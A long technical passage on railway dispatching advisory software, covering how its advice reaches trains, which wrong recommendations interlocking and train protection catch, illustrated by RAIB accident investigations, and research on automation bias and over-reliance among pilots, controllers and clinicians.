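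The task force wants a later version of ADA-PMB to send German drivers continuous driving recommendations through equipment on the train. A dispatching decision would then reach the signaller and the driver by separate channels, possibly at different times.

### Timings for an automatic train

ATO equipment needs more data than a driver does. A segment profile describes a stretch of track, including its gradients, speed limits and stopping points. A journey profile lists the segments a train will use and the times it should pass or stop at particular points. To carry out the overtaking, the TMS sends new journey profiles to the trackside ATO equipment, which passes them to the trains and sends back the trains' status reports.

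AZD Praha and Hitachi tested this exchange on a Czech line with simulated disturbances. The experimental train ran at GoA3, so no driver could question a strange new timing.

The permission to move is sent separately, from route setting through the interlocking to ETCS. This separation limits the harm if only part of the change arrives. If train 1234 still has its old departure time of 10:02 but the route is set for train 567, 1234 has no movement authority and stays where it is. If the dispatcher cancels the overtaking and the change reaches only the interlocking, 1234 may wait at a clear signal until 10:05. Either mismatch wastes time, but neither gives a train permission to enter occupied track.

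A plan that contains no conflicts can also lead to them when trains run. The TMS sets times at certain points, and ATO controls each train's speed between them. One train may run as fast as it can and then coast, while another holds a lower speed throughout. ProRail, the Dutch infrastructure manager, and Delft University of Technology therefore added a program between the TMS and the trains. It calculates when each train would occupy each section under three driving strategies and looks for overlaps. Where it finds one, it adds timing points or narrows the permitted time windows. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, it sends it back to the TMS for a new plan.

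In the simulator, trains slowed early for a delayed train ahead instead of braking repeatedly behind it. The program checks the accepted plan before it reaches the trains, but only for overlaps in time. It does not check whether the overtaking was worthwhile.

### Read-only advice and write access

A supplier can give the advisory software very different levels of access to the control system. In the German pilots, the software reads data and displays the result in its own window, so a software error or an intruder can mislead the dispatcher but cannot request a route. If the software had write access, the same error could cause a route request within seconds.

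According to an undated RailUK article, British planners intended to introduce decision support at Romford in stages, first with an isolated system that would help staff make decisions and then with a fully integrated one. The article adds that integrating such systems into existing signalling technology had proved harder than expected.

Showing advice on the main control screen is an intermediate step. The software still can't request a route, but its messages enter a system that staff trust for other purposes, so an intruder who altered them could place false advice beside genuine train positions. A read-only program in a separate window could sit behind a data diode, a device that lets data through in one direction only. That arrangement no longer works once the program has to send data back to the main screen.

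Transport for NSW's interface standard requires electrical isolation between the interlocking and the TMS, and forbids the TMS from introducing new hazards. It also requires protection against cyberattack under the railway specification CLC/TS 50701. According to the standard, the communication protocols it covers lack some of the recommended defences, so they must run over a tightly controlled type of network or have other security measures around them. Its companion standard applies industrial cybersecurity rules to every TMS component, even one in the cloud, so a railway could not avoid the rules by hosting the recommendation software elsewhere.

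### Acceptances, time limits and second checks

How much protection a signaller adds depends on whether they judge the advice afresh. Suppose, for illustration, that a dispatcher and a signaller each miss one in ten wrong recommendations. If they judge separately, one in a hundred gets past both. If the signaller simply trusts the dispatcher's acceptance, one in ten still does. A safety argument that multiplies the two error rates therefore needs evidence that the signaller judges the advice independently.

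Some systems act without an operator's approval under certain conditions. Mermec's Italian prototype has a semi-automatic mode in which an operator approves each solution, but the automatic function takes over in emergencies. Its safety case therefore could not rely on the operator's approval in an emergency.

A time limit can also have opposite effects when staff are overloaded. The German arrangement loses useful advice, whereas the Austrian prototype carries out advice that nobody has examined when its countdown ends. A dispatcher using the prototype can pause the automation, compare the alternatives, and select and confirm one, but must act before time runs out.

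Any time limit on advice should also depend on where the trains are. The advice on the overtaking expires when train 1234 passes the last point at which the signaller can still send it into the side track. A fixed limit of three minutes might be too long for a train close to the station and needlessly short for one 20 minutes away. The software could also repeat its comparison with current traffic each time somebody presses "accept", to detect any change between the dispatcher's acceptance and the signaller's.

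Automatic checks also need some independence. Transport for NSW requires an integrity check whenever the TMS receives or changes a timetable. Such a check can find a missing route code or an impossible time. But if the data understate train 1234's length by 80 metres, a second program that uses the same data will also calculate that the train fits in the side track. The program would need another source of data, such as a measurement from trackside equipment, to find that error.

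### Work that was also a check

Each step towards integration takes a task away from somebody, and some of those tasks gave people a chance to notice a mistake:

| Task | Separate window and telephone | Acceptance on screen | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the trains | Dispatcher searches the main screen | Software marks the place | Software marks the place |
| Pass on the decision | Dispatcher explains it to the signaller | Signaller reads it and clicks | Software changes the plan |
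| Request the routes | Signaller | Signaller | Software |
| People who judge the overtaking | Two, in conversation | Two, separately | One, or none if acceptance is automatic too |

In the example of the train with the wrong length, a signaller who knows the station and receives the advice by telephone might well say that 1234 is too long for the side track today. On screen, the same signaller sees two train numbers and an "accept" button, and would have to think of the length unprompted. With automatic route setting, no signaller needs to look at the advice. Train 1234 enters the side track and its rear stays on the points, so the interlocking blocks the route for 567, leaving both trains safe but stuck.

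Replacing the telephone may still be justified. Callers mishear train numbers, and a check that dispatchers skip whenever they are busy offers little protection when it is most needed. A digital chain can block an acceptance for a closed track and record who accepted what and when. The Swedish developers also reasonably say that their software relieves controllers of tedious minor updates.

But nobody designed the old checks as safety measures, so a list of functions to automate is unlikely to include them. While the pilot projects still use the telephone, DB InfraGO could record how often signallers object to a recommendation and why. Objections about train length or a blocked side track would show which data the new screen must display and which conditions the software must test.

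## Which wrong recommendations the signalling stops and which it does not

When train 1234 is too long for the side track, the interlocking keeps both trains safe. This example does not show that advice from software above the interlocking is always safe. Only if that were so would there be no need to examine how the software reaches its advice.

### Conflicting routes and excess speed

Signalling is best at stopping recommendations that would create conflicting routes. Suppose the software recommends running train 567 through station X while train 1234 is still moving into the side track. The interlocking checks only the requested route, so the signal stays red whether the bad advice came from an old snapshot, a faulty priority weight or false output from a language model.

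This protection depends on the interlocking working correctly. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, an archived page from Britain's rail regulator, points out that fallible people design, install, test and repair signalling. Their mistakes can leave it in an unsafe condition, which engineers call a wrong-side failure. At Clapham Junction in 1988, a loose wire gave a driver a proceed signal that should have been red, and 35 people died. *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reports that RAIB has since investigated six failures in which staff did not correctly apply the standards introduced after that accident. At London Waterloo in 2017, leftover test wiring stopped the interlocking from controlling one set of points, and a passenger train hit a stationary engineering train.

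Such faults are rare, and the software's advice doesn't cause them. But the fault at Waterloo was discovered after a line reopened following engineering work, when plans often change and a dispatcher may well be using the software.

Excess speed is the error the signalling stops next most reliably. If a driver advisory system recommends 120 km/h where the limit is 80 km/h, ETCS brakes the train. But not every line has equipment that enforces every limit. On British lines without ETCS, drivers learn of temporary speed restrictions from a weekly notice, trackside signs and a warning that sounds in the cab. These can alert a driver to advice that omits a restriction, but none of them measures the train's speed, and there may be no equipment to brake the train if the driver still follows the advice.

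### A speed restriction that never reached the trains

Train protection can enforce only the speed limits it has received, even where it supervises speed continuously. A 2017 failure on the Cambrian lines in Wales shows how those limits can be lost while the control-room screen still displays them. This case and the three main ones that follow, at Ufton, Bognor Regis and Denbigh Hall, are relevant because staff trusted a display or worked without the interlocking's protection, as users of advisory software also will. None of the four involved machine learning or any program that recommended what to do.

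The Cambrian lines use ETCS without trackside signals or speed signs. Signallers entered temporary speed restrictions at a terminal, and a server passed them to the radio block centre, which sent them to the trains. Seven were in force at the time, all on the approaches to level crossings to give people enough time to see a train coming.

RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) sets out what happened:

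1. Shortly after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted automatically, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased its copy of the temporary restrictions, and the server failed to send them again.
2. Before letting trains run, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on the terminal with a printed list. They matched. Every restriction had a green flag, and the button for resuming service was active, although the software should have disabled it if anything was inconsistent.
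3. The terminal was in fact still showing data from before the restart. An error message would have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room, where nobody normally worked.
4. The next morning, three drivers ran over the line without reporting a problem. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h and then reported a fault with the cab display. Nobody was hurt.

One part of the server's software sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the signallers' display, so when it failed, probably because of a corrupted database, both the restrictions and the means of checking them failed. The designers had built the server to SIL 2 and relied on the signallers' check to reach the higher level the system needed. But nobody had written down that the display must receive its data by a separate path.

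A dispatcher who checks a recommendation on screen could also fail to notice that it is wrong if the software and the screen get their list of restrictions or closures from the same faulty source.

The rule about advice above the interlocking can also fail when the advisory software and the protection system share data. Suppose one database supplies temporary speed restrictions to both the software and ETCS. If a restriction is missing from it, the software recommends too high a speed and ETCS permits it. The software's position in a diagram of the control system is therefore weak evidence of whether the protection is independent of it, so an assessor has to trace each item of data to its origin.

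The control centre later introduced a second restart after each automatic one, with a check of the restrictions against a separate data logger. RAIB also recommended a technical solution so that signallers would not have to do the check. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from the rail regulator, records that recommendation as closed.

### Track workers, level crossings and early permission

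Other hazards involve people on the track, whom the signalling may not detect. RAIB's *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020) examined five types of incident in which the signaller's decision is often, by design, the main barrier to an accident. Of 333 incidents that RAIB could assign to a type of signal box, 178 involved sections of line closed for track workers, though many of these did not lead to a near miss. Another 64 involved people trapped at level crossings that signallers watch by camera, and 45 involved crossings whose users telephone for permission to cross.

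To protect track workers, a signaller checks that the section is empty, sets the signals leading into it to red and applies a reminder to each. A reminder is a physical or software block that stops the signaller from setting a route from that signal. If the decision-support software then recommends diverting train 567 through the section, the signals stay red and the wrong recommendation does no harm.

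But this protection works only if the signaller has chosen the right signals and checked that no train has already passed them. Near East Langton in 2014, a signaller confused signals LR224 and LR244 and believed that a train had left the section. Five track workers moved clear two or three seconds before the train passed at 102 mph (164 km/h).

A forecast could cause the same kind of mistake. When a farmer telephones to ask to take a tractor over a crossing, the signaller has to judge whether there is time before the next train. The display may show only that a train is somewhere within a long section, so a predicted arrival time would seem to be the information the signaller needs.

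Suppose there is such a crossing just before station Y. While the plan keeps train 567 behind train 1234, the forecast shows no train at the crossing until about 10:18. The dispatcher then accepts the recommended overtaking, which brings 567 to the crossing at about 10:12. A signaller still relying on the earlier forecast might let the tractor cross at 10:11. The tractor would then be in front of a train, even though the recommendation is good, the route is free of conflicts and the signals are working.

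A current forecast would reduce this danger but not remove it. Dispatching software predicts when a train will probably arrive, but the signaller needs to know the earliest time it could arrive. A forecast that is two minutes out may be good enough for deciding which train goes first and still be dangerous at a crossing. Permission to cross or start work should therefore depend on where trains actually are and how fast they could run.

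### A crossing under local control

At Ufton in Berkshire, approaching trains normally lowered the level crossing's barriers automatically, but the railway signals worked independently of the barriers. On Sunday 4 September 2011, an attendant had to operate the barriers because of engineering work. Before clearing the signal for a train, the signaller was supposed to warn its driver and tell the attendant to close the crossing. A reminder on the signal served as a prompt.

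At about 12:17, while on the telephone to the person in charge of the engineering work, the signaller removed reminders from five signals, including the one protecting Ufton. Nine minutes later, during another call, he set a route over the crossing without warning the driver or the attendant. He rang the crossing about a minute before the train arrived, but the attendant was 17 metres away, expected calls on a mobile phone and did not answer. The train crossed at 61 mph (98 km/h) with the barriers raised. A car stopped about two metres from the nearest rail.

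RAIB's *Near miss incident at Ufton Automatic Half Barrier Crossing, Berkshire* (2012) identifies the signaller's workload as a probable cause. In a period of 14 minutes and 13 seconds, his telephone calls and control operations added up to 14 minutes and 3 seconds of work. The longest gap between calls was 85 seconds. The message about the barriers also appeared to one side of the track diagram, where a signaller following the line of the route could miss it.

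Five software recommendations that each took 20 seconds to read and answer would have occupied him for 100 seconds, longer than his longest gap. They could have distracted him from the crossing even if all five were correct. Correct advice can therefore add to the danger by creating more work.

Automation can also reduce this workload. RAIB noted in its 2020 investigation that automatic route setting normally lets one signaller handle much more traffic. But the workload rises again when the signaller has to override it. Some signallers apply reminders to keep the software off certain routes. A reminder on the screen may then mean either that people are at risk there or that the signaller doesn't want the software to use that track, which could make it easier to remove the wrong one.

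### Past a red signal

When a signal will not clear, the signaller may, in certain circumstances, authorise a driver to pass it at red. This spoken authority bypasses the interlocking, which may still be correctly detecting a danger.

*Passenger train derailment at Bognor Regis station, West Sussex, 22 October 2020* (2020) describes how a failed battery left too little power to move several sets of points fully. The signaller could not clear the signals for an incoming empty train, so he authorised its driver to pass two of them at red. The train went into a siding instead of the platform. He then authorised a late passenger train to leave past another red signal. The points beyond it had stopped between their two positions, and the train's front wheels dropped between the rails. The train was moving at about 5 mph (8 km/h), and none of the roughly 12 passengers was hurt.

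The interlocking had held the signal at red because the points were not secure. The indicator lamps for those points were probably blank too, but the signaller relied on the positions of his levers, which he repeatedly compared with a locally produced reference sheet. The levers matched the sheet, but with motor-driven points a lever shows only what the signaller has commanded, not where the points are. The signaller was also under time pressure and probably tired.

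The reference sheet was a simple form of decision support. It listed the right actions for a railway in working order but did not show the state of the points that morning. Dispatching software could make a similar mistake if it treated a commanded movement as complete. A screen that shows a growing delay beside a recommended departure might also encourage a signaller to look for a way past the red signal instead of finding out why it is red.

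Spoken authority to pass a red signal can create the conflicting routes that the interlocking normally prevents. At Heaton Norris, near Stockport, in 2017, a failed freight train kept the signals on two lines at red. The signaller authorised two passenger trains to pass them, although points still set for an earlier train would take one into the path of the other. One driver saw the points and stopped. The other train ran through them at 30 mph (48 km/h), narrowly missing the side of the first.

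If software had recommended an order for those two trains, the interlocking would not have protected them once the signaller had authorised both movements. The software would need data on which signals drivers had permission to pass at red, but that permission may be given by telephone and recorded only on a paper form.

### Paths that do not suit the train

A route can be free of conflicts and still be wrong for a particular train. An ordinary interlocking will clear a route for an electric train onto a track without overhead wires, or for a wide freight load past a structure it would hit. ETCS can check some of these limits against the train's data, provided the railway has supplied the limits and the data are correct. Otherwise, the signaller or driver has to notice that the route is unsuitable.

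The path at Denbigh Hall South Junction, north of Bletchley, was unsuitable for any train. On 26 June 2025, a passenger train failed at Bletchley and could be driven only from its northern cab. A derailed maintenance vehicle had blocked the signalled route north, so the train had to travel north for about a mile along a southbound track before crossing to the northbound one.

The signalling shift manager, who had 27 years' experience, told the signaller to make the crossing at a particular set of points. These were switch diamond points, which are movable rails where one track crosses another at a shallow angle. A train can pass over them along its own track but cannot use them to change tracks.

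The signaller questioned the plan, and the shift manager confirmed it. After setting up the path, the signaller still thought it didn't look quite right, but a second signaller looked at the screen and believed it was correct. Each of the three thought somebody else had made the formal check. Nobody noticed a gap in the track line on the screen, which showed that the path was broken. The signaller called the driver 40 seconds after completing the path, having spent about half that time setting routes further along the line.

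The driver had slowed to 15 mph (24 km/h), the maximum for such a movement over points, but had only about six seconds to see how the points were set. The front of the train derailed, but none of the four staff on board was hurt. RAIB's *Derailment at Denbigh Hall South Junction, near Bletchley, Buckinghamshire* (2026) explains that the signalling provided "no controls or checks" because no signalled route existed in that direction. The reminder on the points had even prevented them from moving out of the wrong position.

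Here the wrong recommendation came from an experienced colleague, and two signallers accepted it partly because they trusted that colleague's judgement. Staff may come to trust software in the same way, especially after months of good advice. RAIB found 32 other relevant events during wrong-direction movements between January 2015 and June 2025. None led to a derailment, but in 13 of them signallers had set up the path incorrectly.

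Software with an accurate track model might also have prevented this accident by finding the gap immediately and rejecting the path. But the model would have to include movements for which no signalled route exists. A dispatching program built only around signalled routes could not have checked the shift manager's idea.

### Passengers on a stationary train

In interlocking terms, a stationary train behind a red signal is in a safe state, but the people on board may still be at risk. They may need medical help, the heating or cooling may fail, and some passengers may eventually force the doors and climb down beside a line that other trains are using. At Bletchley, although the failed train was at a platform, passengers who wanted to get off pulled the alarm handles so often that the driver had to interrupt the search for the fault.

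The kind of objective that ADA-PMB uses could lead to a long wait for one train, because holding it for an hour counts the same as delaying 60 equally weighted trains by a minute each. With a 20-minute window, the software could only reach the hour by recommending one shorter wait after another, and each extra minute would count the same however long the passengers had already been waiting. A limit on waiting time outside stations would prevent this if somebody added it to the model. Otherwise, somebody in the control room would have to watch for the problem.

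### How much of the rule survives

Wrong advice about the order of trains should not cause a collision between trains if they use only signalled routes, staff do not authorise anyone to pass a red signal, and the interlocking and train protection work correctly with the right data. Track workers and people at crossings need separate protection.

All these accidents and near misses happened without advisory software, so they show the dangers of railway work rather than of advice. Good advice might make some of them less likely, for example by reducing the number of trains stopped at red signals and therefore the number of telephone calls. But software that is good at finding diversions could also send more trains over unusual routes, often while signallers are already dealing with a failure. Incident reports cannot show which effect is larger, because they do not record how many such movements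 ended safely.

The software could at least check whether it is working within those limits. At Ufton, the signalling centre's computer already had the status of the crossing, and RAIB suggested using this information to warn signallers who removed a reminder or failed to apply one. A recommendation system could use the same information to mark any advice that would send a train over a crossing under local control. It could instead withhold that advice, but the dispatcher would then have to find another plan without its help.

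## What automation bias is, how it is measured and what other transport shows

AI advice to send a train over a crossing under local control can pass every test in the interlocking, so a person has to notice that it is wrong. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people notice such errors, first in airline pilots and later in air traffic controllers, doctors and many students. Fewer studies cover railway staff, so most of the definitions, measures and numbers come from other fields.

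### Omission errors and commission errors

In a 1998 study of pilots in highly automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term automation bias for two kinds of error that people make when they use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking and thinking for themselves.

A dispatcher makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite available evidence against it, for example by accepting a diversion onto a track that another window on the same desk lists as closed. An omission error means missing a problem because the software did not report it. For example, the track diagram may show two trains heading for the same platform, but the dispatcher does nothing because no warning symbol appears.

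Complacency is a closely related term for poor monitoring of automation that seems to be working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on both and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays a central part in both.

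Over-trust is the belief that a system is more capable or reliable than it is. It can cause either kind of error, but people can also make both kinds without over-trusting the system.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts accepting wrong advice as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against it. By that standard, the signallers on the Cambrian lines in 2017 did not show automation bias, because they made the required check and had nothing in front of them that contradicted the display.

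Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, the dispatcher accepts the diversion without opening the list of closures. In the strong form, the dispatcher reads that the track is closed but accepts the diversion anyway, assuming the software must be right. A more prominent list of closures might help with the weak form but would do little about the strong one.

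### A false engine fire

In one of the best-known experiments, Mosier, Palmer and Degani simulated an engine fire in 1992 and gave some pilots an automated checklist that advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of these pilots followed the advice, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

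Researchers reminded pilots of five indications, besides a fire warning, that accompany a real fire, and then showed them a false warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut down the engine. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared. A dispatcher's honest account of checking a recommendation may therefore be poor evidence that the check took place.

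Neither experiment shows whether an aid does more good than harm overall. To find out, researchers need to compare people with and without the aid over many events, most of which it handles correctly. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes such a comparison with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button when their aircraft passed marked points on a map.

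Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
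| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | None given |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the score on the 12 events where the aid failed. People could handle these events well by themselves, as students without the aid got almost all 12 right, but students with it got fewer than six right. The aid was still useful overall, because its users got about 11 more events right when it worked and about six fewer when it failed.

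An average score can hide the few new errors that come with many small gains. The gains outweigh the errors if the 12 failures are no worse than the other 88 events, but in a control room one of the 12 might be more serious because it involves track workers.

The students were earning course credit and no lives were at risk, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a dispatcher would accept wrong advice. The comparison between the two groups is more informative, because both faced the same events with the same motivation.

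### Effort, deference, attention and shared responsibility

Researchers have proposed several causes for these errors. The simplest is that checking takes effort, which people avoid when they can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction required extra work. They were also less likely to do so if they had a favourable attitude to AI, which suggests a second cause, deference to the machine.

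Skitka tried to separate the two with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each time, they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were, then chose which engine to shut down. Most followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no general preference for the computer. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, gave the same overall result. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. If they looked and then dismissed it, they should have favoured the computer in the scenarios too.

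That conclusion probably goes too far for experts reading difficult evidence. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The least experienced rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The evidence against a wrong suggestion was the mammogram itself, which the radiologists almost certainly opened. They may have looked at it less carefully, or seen an ambiguous patch and deferred to the AI. Much of a dispatcher's evidence is also open to interpretation. Predicting whether a late train will recover three minutes before the next junction takes more judgement than seeing whether a gauge is in the red zone.

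Divided attention makes both problems worse. The signaller at Ufton had 14 minutes of work to do in 14 minutes, so he could not have examined a recommendation properly however much he distrusted it. Jovchevski and colleagues would not count an error made under an unreasonable workload as automation bias. But a heavy workload is not necessary, because reviews of medical studies have found the same errors among people with only one task.

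The last proposed cause is shared responsibility. People often work less hard in a group than alone, and an automated aid may have the same effect as a colleague. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The feeling may not have caused the errors, because students reported it in a questionnaire afterwards and may have been explaining their own behaviour.

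Adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors of either kind when Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and the other helped to monitor while doing multiplication problems. This result is a warning for the German plan to have a dispatcher and then a signaller accept each recommendation. The parallel is loose, because a signaller has separate duties and local knowledge, while the second student had the same display as the first.

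### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

Romeo and Conti use Lee and See's definition of trust, which is the attitude that an automated agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does, such as pressing "accept", and only observation can measure it. It often differs from trust, which a questionnaire can measure.

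Skitka's students, for example, estimated that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions. In another study in Romeo and Conti's review, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI system lower in quality than advice labelled as human, yet relied on it anyway. Küper and colleagues found that trust explained at most about 24% of the variation in how much medical staff relied on AI advice.

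People can also trust the software but reject its advice because explaining it to a colleague would take too long. DB InfraGO's dispatchers leave some of ADA-PMB's recommendations unused because telephoning a colleague takes time, and a survey of their trust in the software would not show this.

A railway can't find out whether its dispatchers will catch the software's errors by asking them how much they trust it. The usual aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, and a railway shouldn't seek more trust for its own sake. But even a dispatcher who knows exactly how reliable the software is still has to decide, in each case, whether to check it.

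### Fifty recommendations a shift

Measuring reliance requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Researchers can then calculate:

- over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that people accept;
- under-reliance, the share of right recommendations that they reject;
- the benefit of the advice, which is the accuracy of people who have it minus the accuracy of the same or similar people without it.

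Some researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then count how often people switch. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first answer. If a dispatcher expects train 567 to be 4 minutes late, the software forecasts 10 and the dispatcher settles on 7, the weight is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. A weight of 1 means the dispatcher adopted the software's figure.

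Suppose a dispatcher receives 50 recommendations in a shift and 98% are correct. On average, one per shift is wrong. If errors occur independently, about 36% of shifts will contain no wrong recommendations, 37% will contain one and 26% will contain two or more. A dispatcher could easily work several days without encountering a significant error.

Three imaginary dispatchers each receive 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, over 20 shifts. Anna accepts everything. Ben checks carefully and catches most of the errors, but also rejects some good advice. Carla rejects a few recommendations more or less at random, perhaps when a phone call distracts her.

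| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted, of 1,000 | 1,000 | 943 | 943 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 20 | 2 | 19 |
| Right recommendations rejected, of 980 | 0 | 39 | 56 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 980 | 959 | 925 |

Ben and Carla both have an acceptance rate of 94.3%, but Ben stops 18 errors and Carla stops one. The acceptance rate therefore cannot show whether somebody is checking.

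Anna has the best record of correct decisions, although she adds nothing to the software. A manager who judged dispatchers by punctuality in an ordinary month would probably rank her first. Ben rejects 39 good recommendations to stop 18 bad ones, so his checking reduces harm overall only if accepting a bad recommendation does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a good one.

Anna may also be acting rationally. Suppose a check takes one minute and finds 90% of errors. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, she would have to make about 56 checks, taking 56 minutes, to find one error. If a typical error causes five minutes of train delay, her time is better spent on other work. If an error could put a train on a track where people are working, the checks are worth the time. So whether to follow the advice without checking depends on how often it is wrong, how long a check takes, how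 likely the check is to find the error and how bad the consequences could be. The consequences vary enormously between recommendations, so a single average for all 50 is of little use to an assessor.

Measuring somebody's over-reliance in live operation also takes a long time. After 20 shifts, Ben has accepted 2 of 20 wrong recommendations, or 10%. With so few cases, his true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 32%. Real errors also tend to come in groups, because one missing track closure can spoil every recommendation for an afternoon. And somebody has to decide afterwards which recommendations were wrong, without knowing how the alternative would have turned out.

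None of these figures includes omission errors. If the software fails to report a conflict, there is no recommendation to accept or reject, so the log of acceptances does not record the case. Finding these cases requires searching the traffic records for conflicts the software should have reported, or planting some in a simulator.

### Advice to air traffic controllers

Air traffic control is the closest of these fields to dispatching. Controllers watch many aircraft at once and look for future conflicts, in which two aircraft would come closer than the permitted distance. They resolve these conflicts by changing an aircraft's heading, height or speed.

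*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* describes an experiment in which 24 participants each judged 2,400 times whether two aircraft would come too close, either unaided or with advice that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice made them more accurate, while wrong advice made them less accurate and slower. The manuscript version, *Modelling Human Use of Automated Advice*, explains this with a mathematical model in which participants still examine the aircraft themselves, but the advice inhibits the answer that disagrees with it, so they need more evidence to choose that answer. The slower responses to wrong advice fit this account, since someone who simply copied the advice would have had no reason to hesitate.

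Partial reliance of this kind may be the best a railway can achieve. Staff would still be less likely to make the right decision after a wrong recommendation than with no recommendation.

Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016) reported a more encouraging result in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*. They gave 24 participants an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. When the aid became unreliable, trust and reliance again moved separately: the participants trusted it less but depended on it as much as before. Their performance did not suffer, perhaps because they could still repair what the aid got wrong. Trapsilawati and colleagues concluded that such aids help in both light and heavy traffic, as long as their reliability stays above a certain threshold.

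Westin, Borst and colleagues studied experienced air traffic controllers in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The analysis covered 18 controllers in Italy, who had an average of about 21 years of experience, and 14 in Sweden, who had about 16. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand so that the researchers could learn how each of them worked. Several weeks later, they completed 18 simulated runs in which an AI agent recommended a new heading for one of two aircraft. Some recommendations matched the controller's own style, some matched the group's average style, and others came from a model that searched for the best solution regardless of anyone's habits.

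Controllers accepted advice more readily when it matched their own style. For the optimised solutions, the distance left between the two aircraft was particularly important, and controllers reacted more favourably when it was similar to the distance they preferred. The study included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether these controllers would have caught any. But it does show another weakness of acceptance rates, which is that dispatchers may accept more recommendations after a software update just because the new recommendations are closer to what they would have chosen themselves, even if they are no better.

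Under-reliance appeared in an earlier project with 16 controllers, which also used disguised replays of their own solutions. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* reports that controllers rejected the replays in 25% of cases, believing that they came from a machine. These rejections do not necessarily show prejudice against automation, because most conflicts have several good solutions and a controller might choose a different one on another day even without a machine involved. The follow-up study therefore also tested how consistent controllers were over time. On the railway, too, there may be more than one right answer, in which case rejecting a correct recommendation does no harm.

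### Thirty-five studies of AI advice

Most of the older experiments used simple automation that announced events or followed fixed rules. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of advice from AI systems, published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven concerned healthcare and five concerned national security. Others dealt with finance, public administration and recruitment, but Romeo and Conti do not list transport among the main fields.

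Many of the studies found over-reliance. In one, 30 physicians read electrocardiograms with automated diagnoses. When the computer offered a single diagnosis, it was wrong half the time. When shown a wrong diagnosis, specialists were about 42% accurate and non-specialists about 27%. Across the review, professional experience protected against over-reliance most consistently, although it only reduced it. Knowledge of AI had a less obvious influence. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with almost no knowledge of AI tended to avoid it, those with a little relied on it too much, and those with a lot had the most balanced approach.

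The review also includes three studies that found no automation bias in their participants' decisions, which is evidence against a general bias. In one, people followed the advice selectively, when it agreed with stereotypes they already held. The other two also pointed to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports one's existing opinion. A dispatcher with this habit who thinks freight trains should always wait would accept wrong advice to hold one and reject right advice to let one go first. Averaged over all recommendations, the dispatcher could still look well calibrated.

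Romeo and Conti did not combine the results into a single rate, which would mean little because the tasks were so different. They searched for studies of automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, so they may have missed work that found people using AI advice sensibly but didn't use those terms. The review is good evidence that the bias occurs in many professions, but weak evidence of how common it is.

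*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on a task of identifying aeroplanes. Participants gave their own answer before seeing advice, and switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates are not comparable with the much higher share of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, because participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI couldn't switch. People who have committed themselves to an answer may also defend it, whereas in a control room the recommendation normally appears first.

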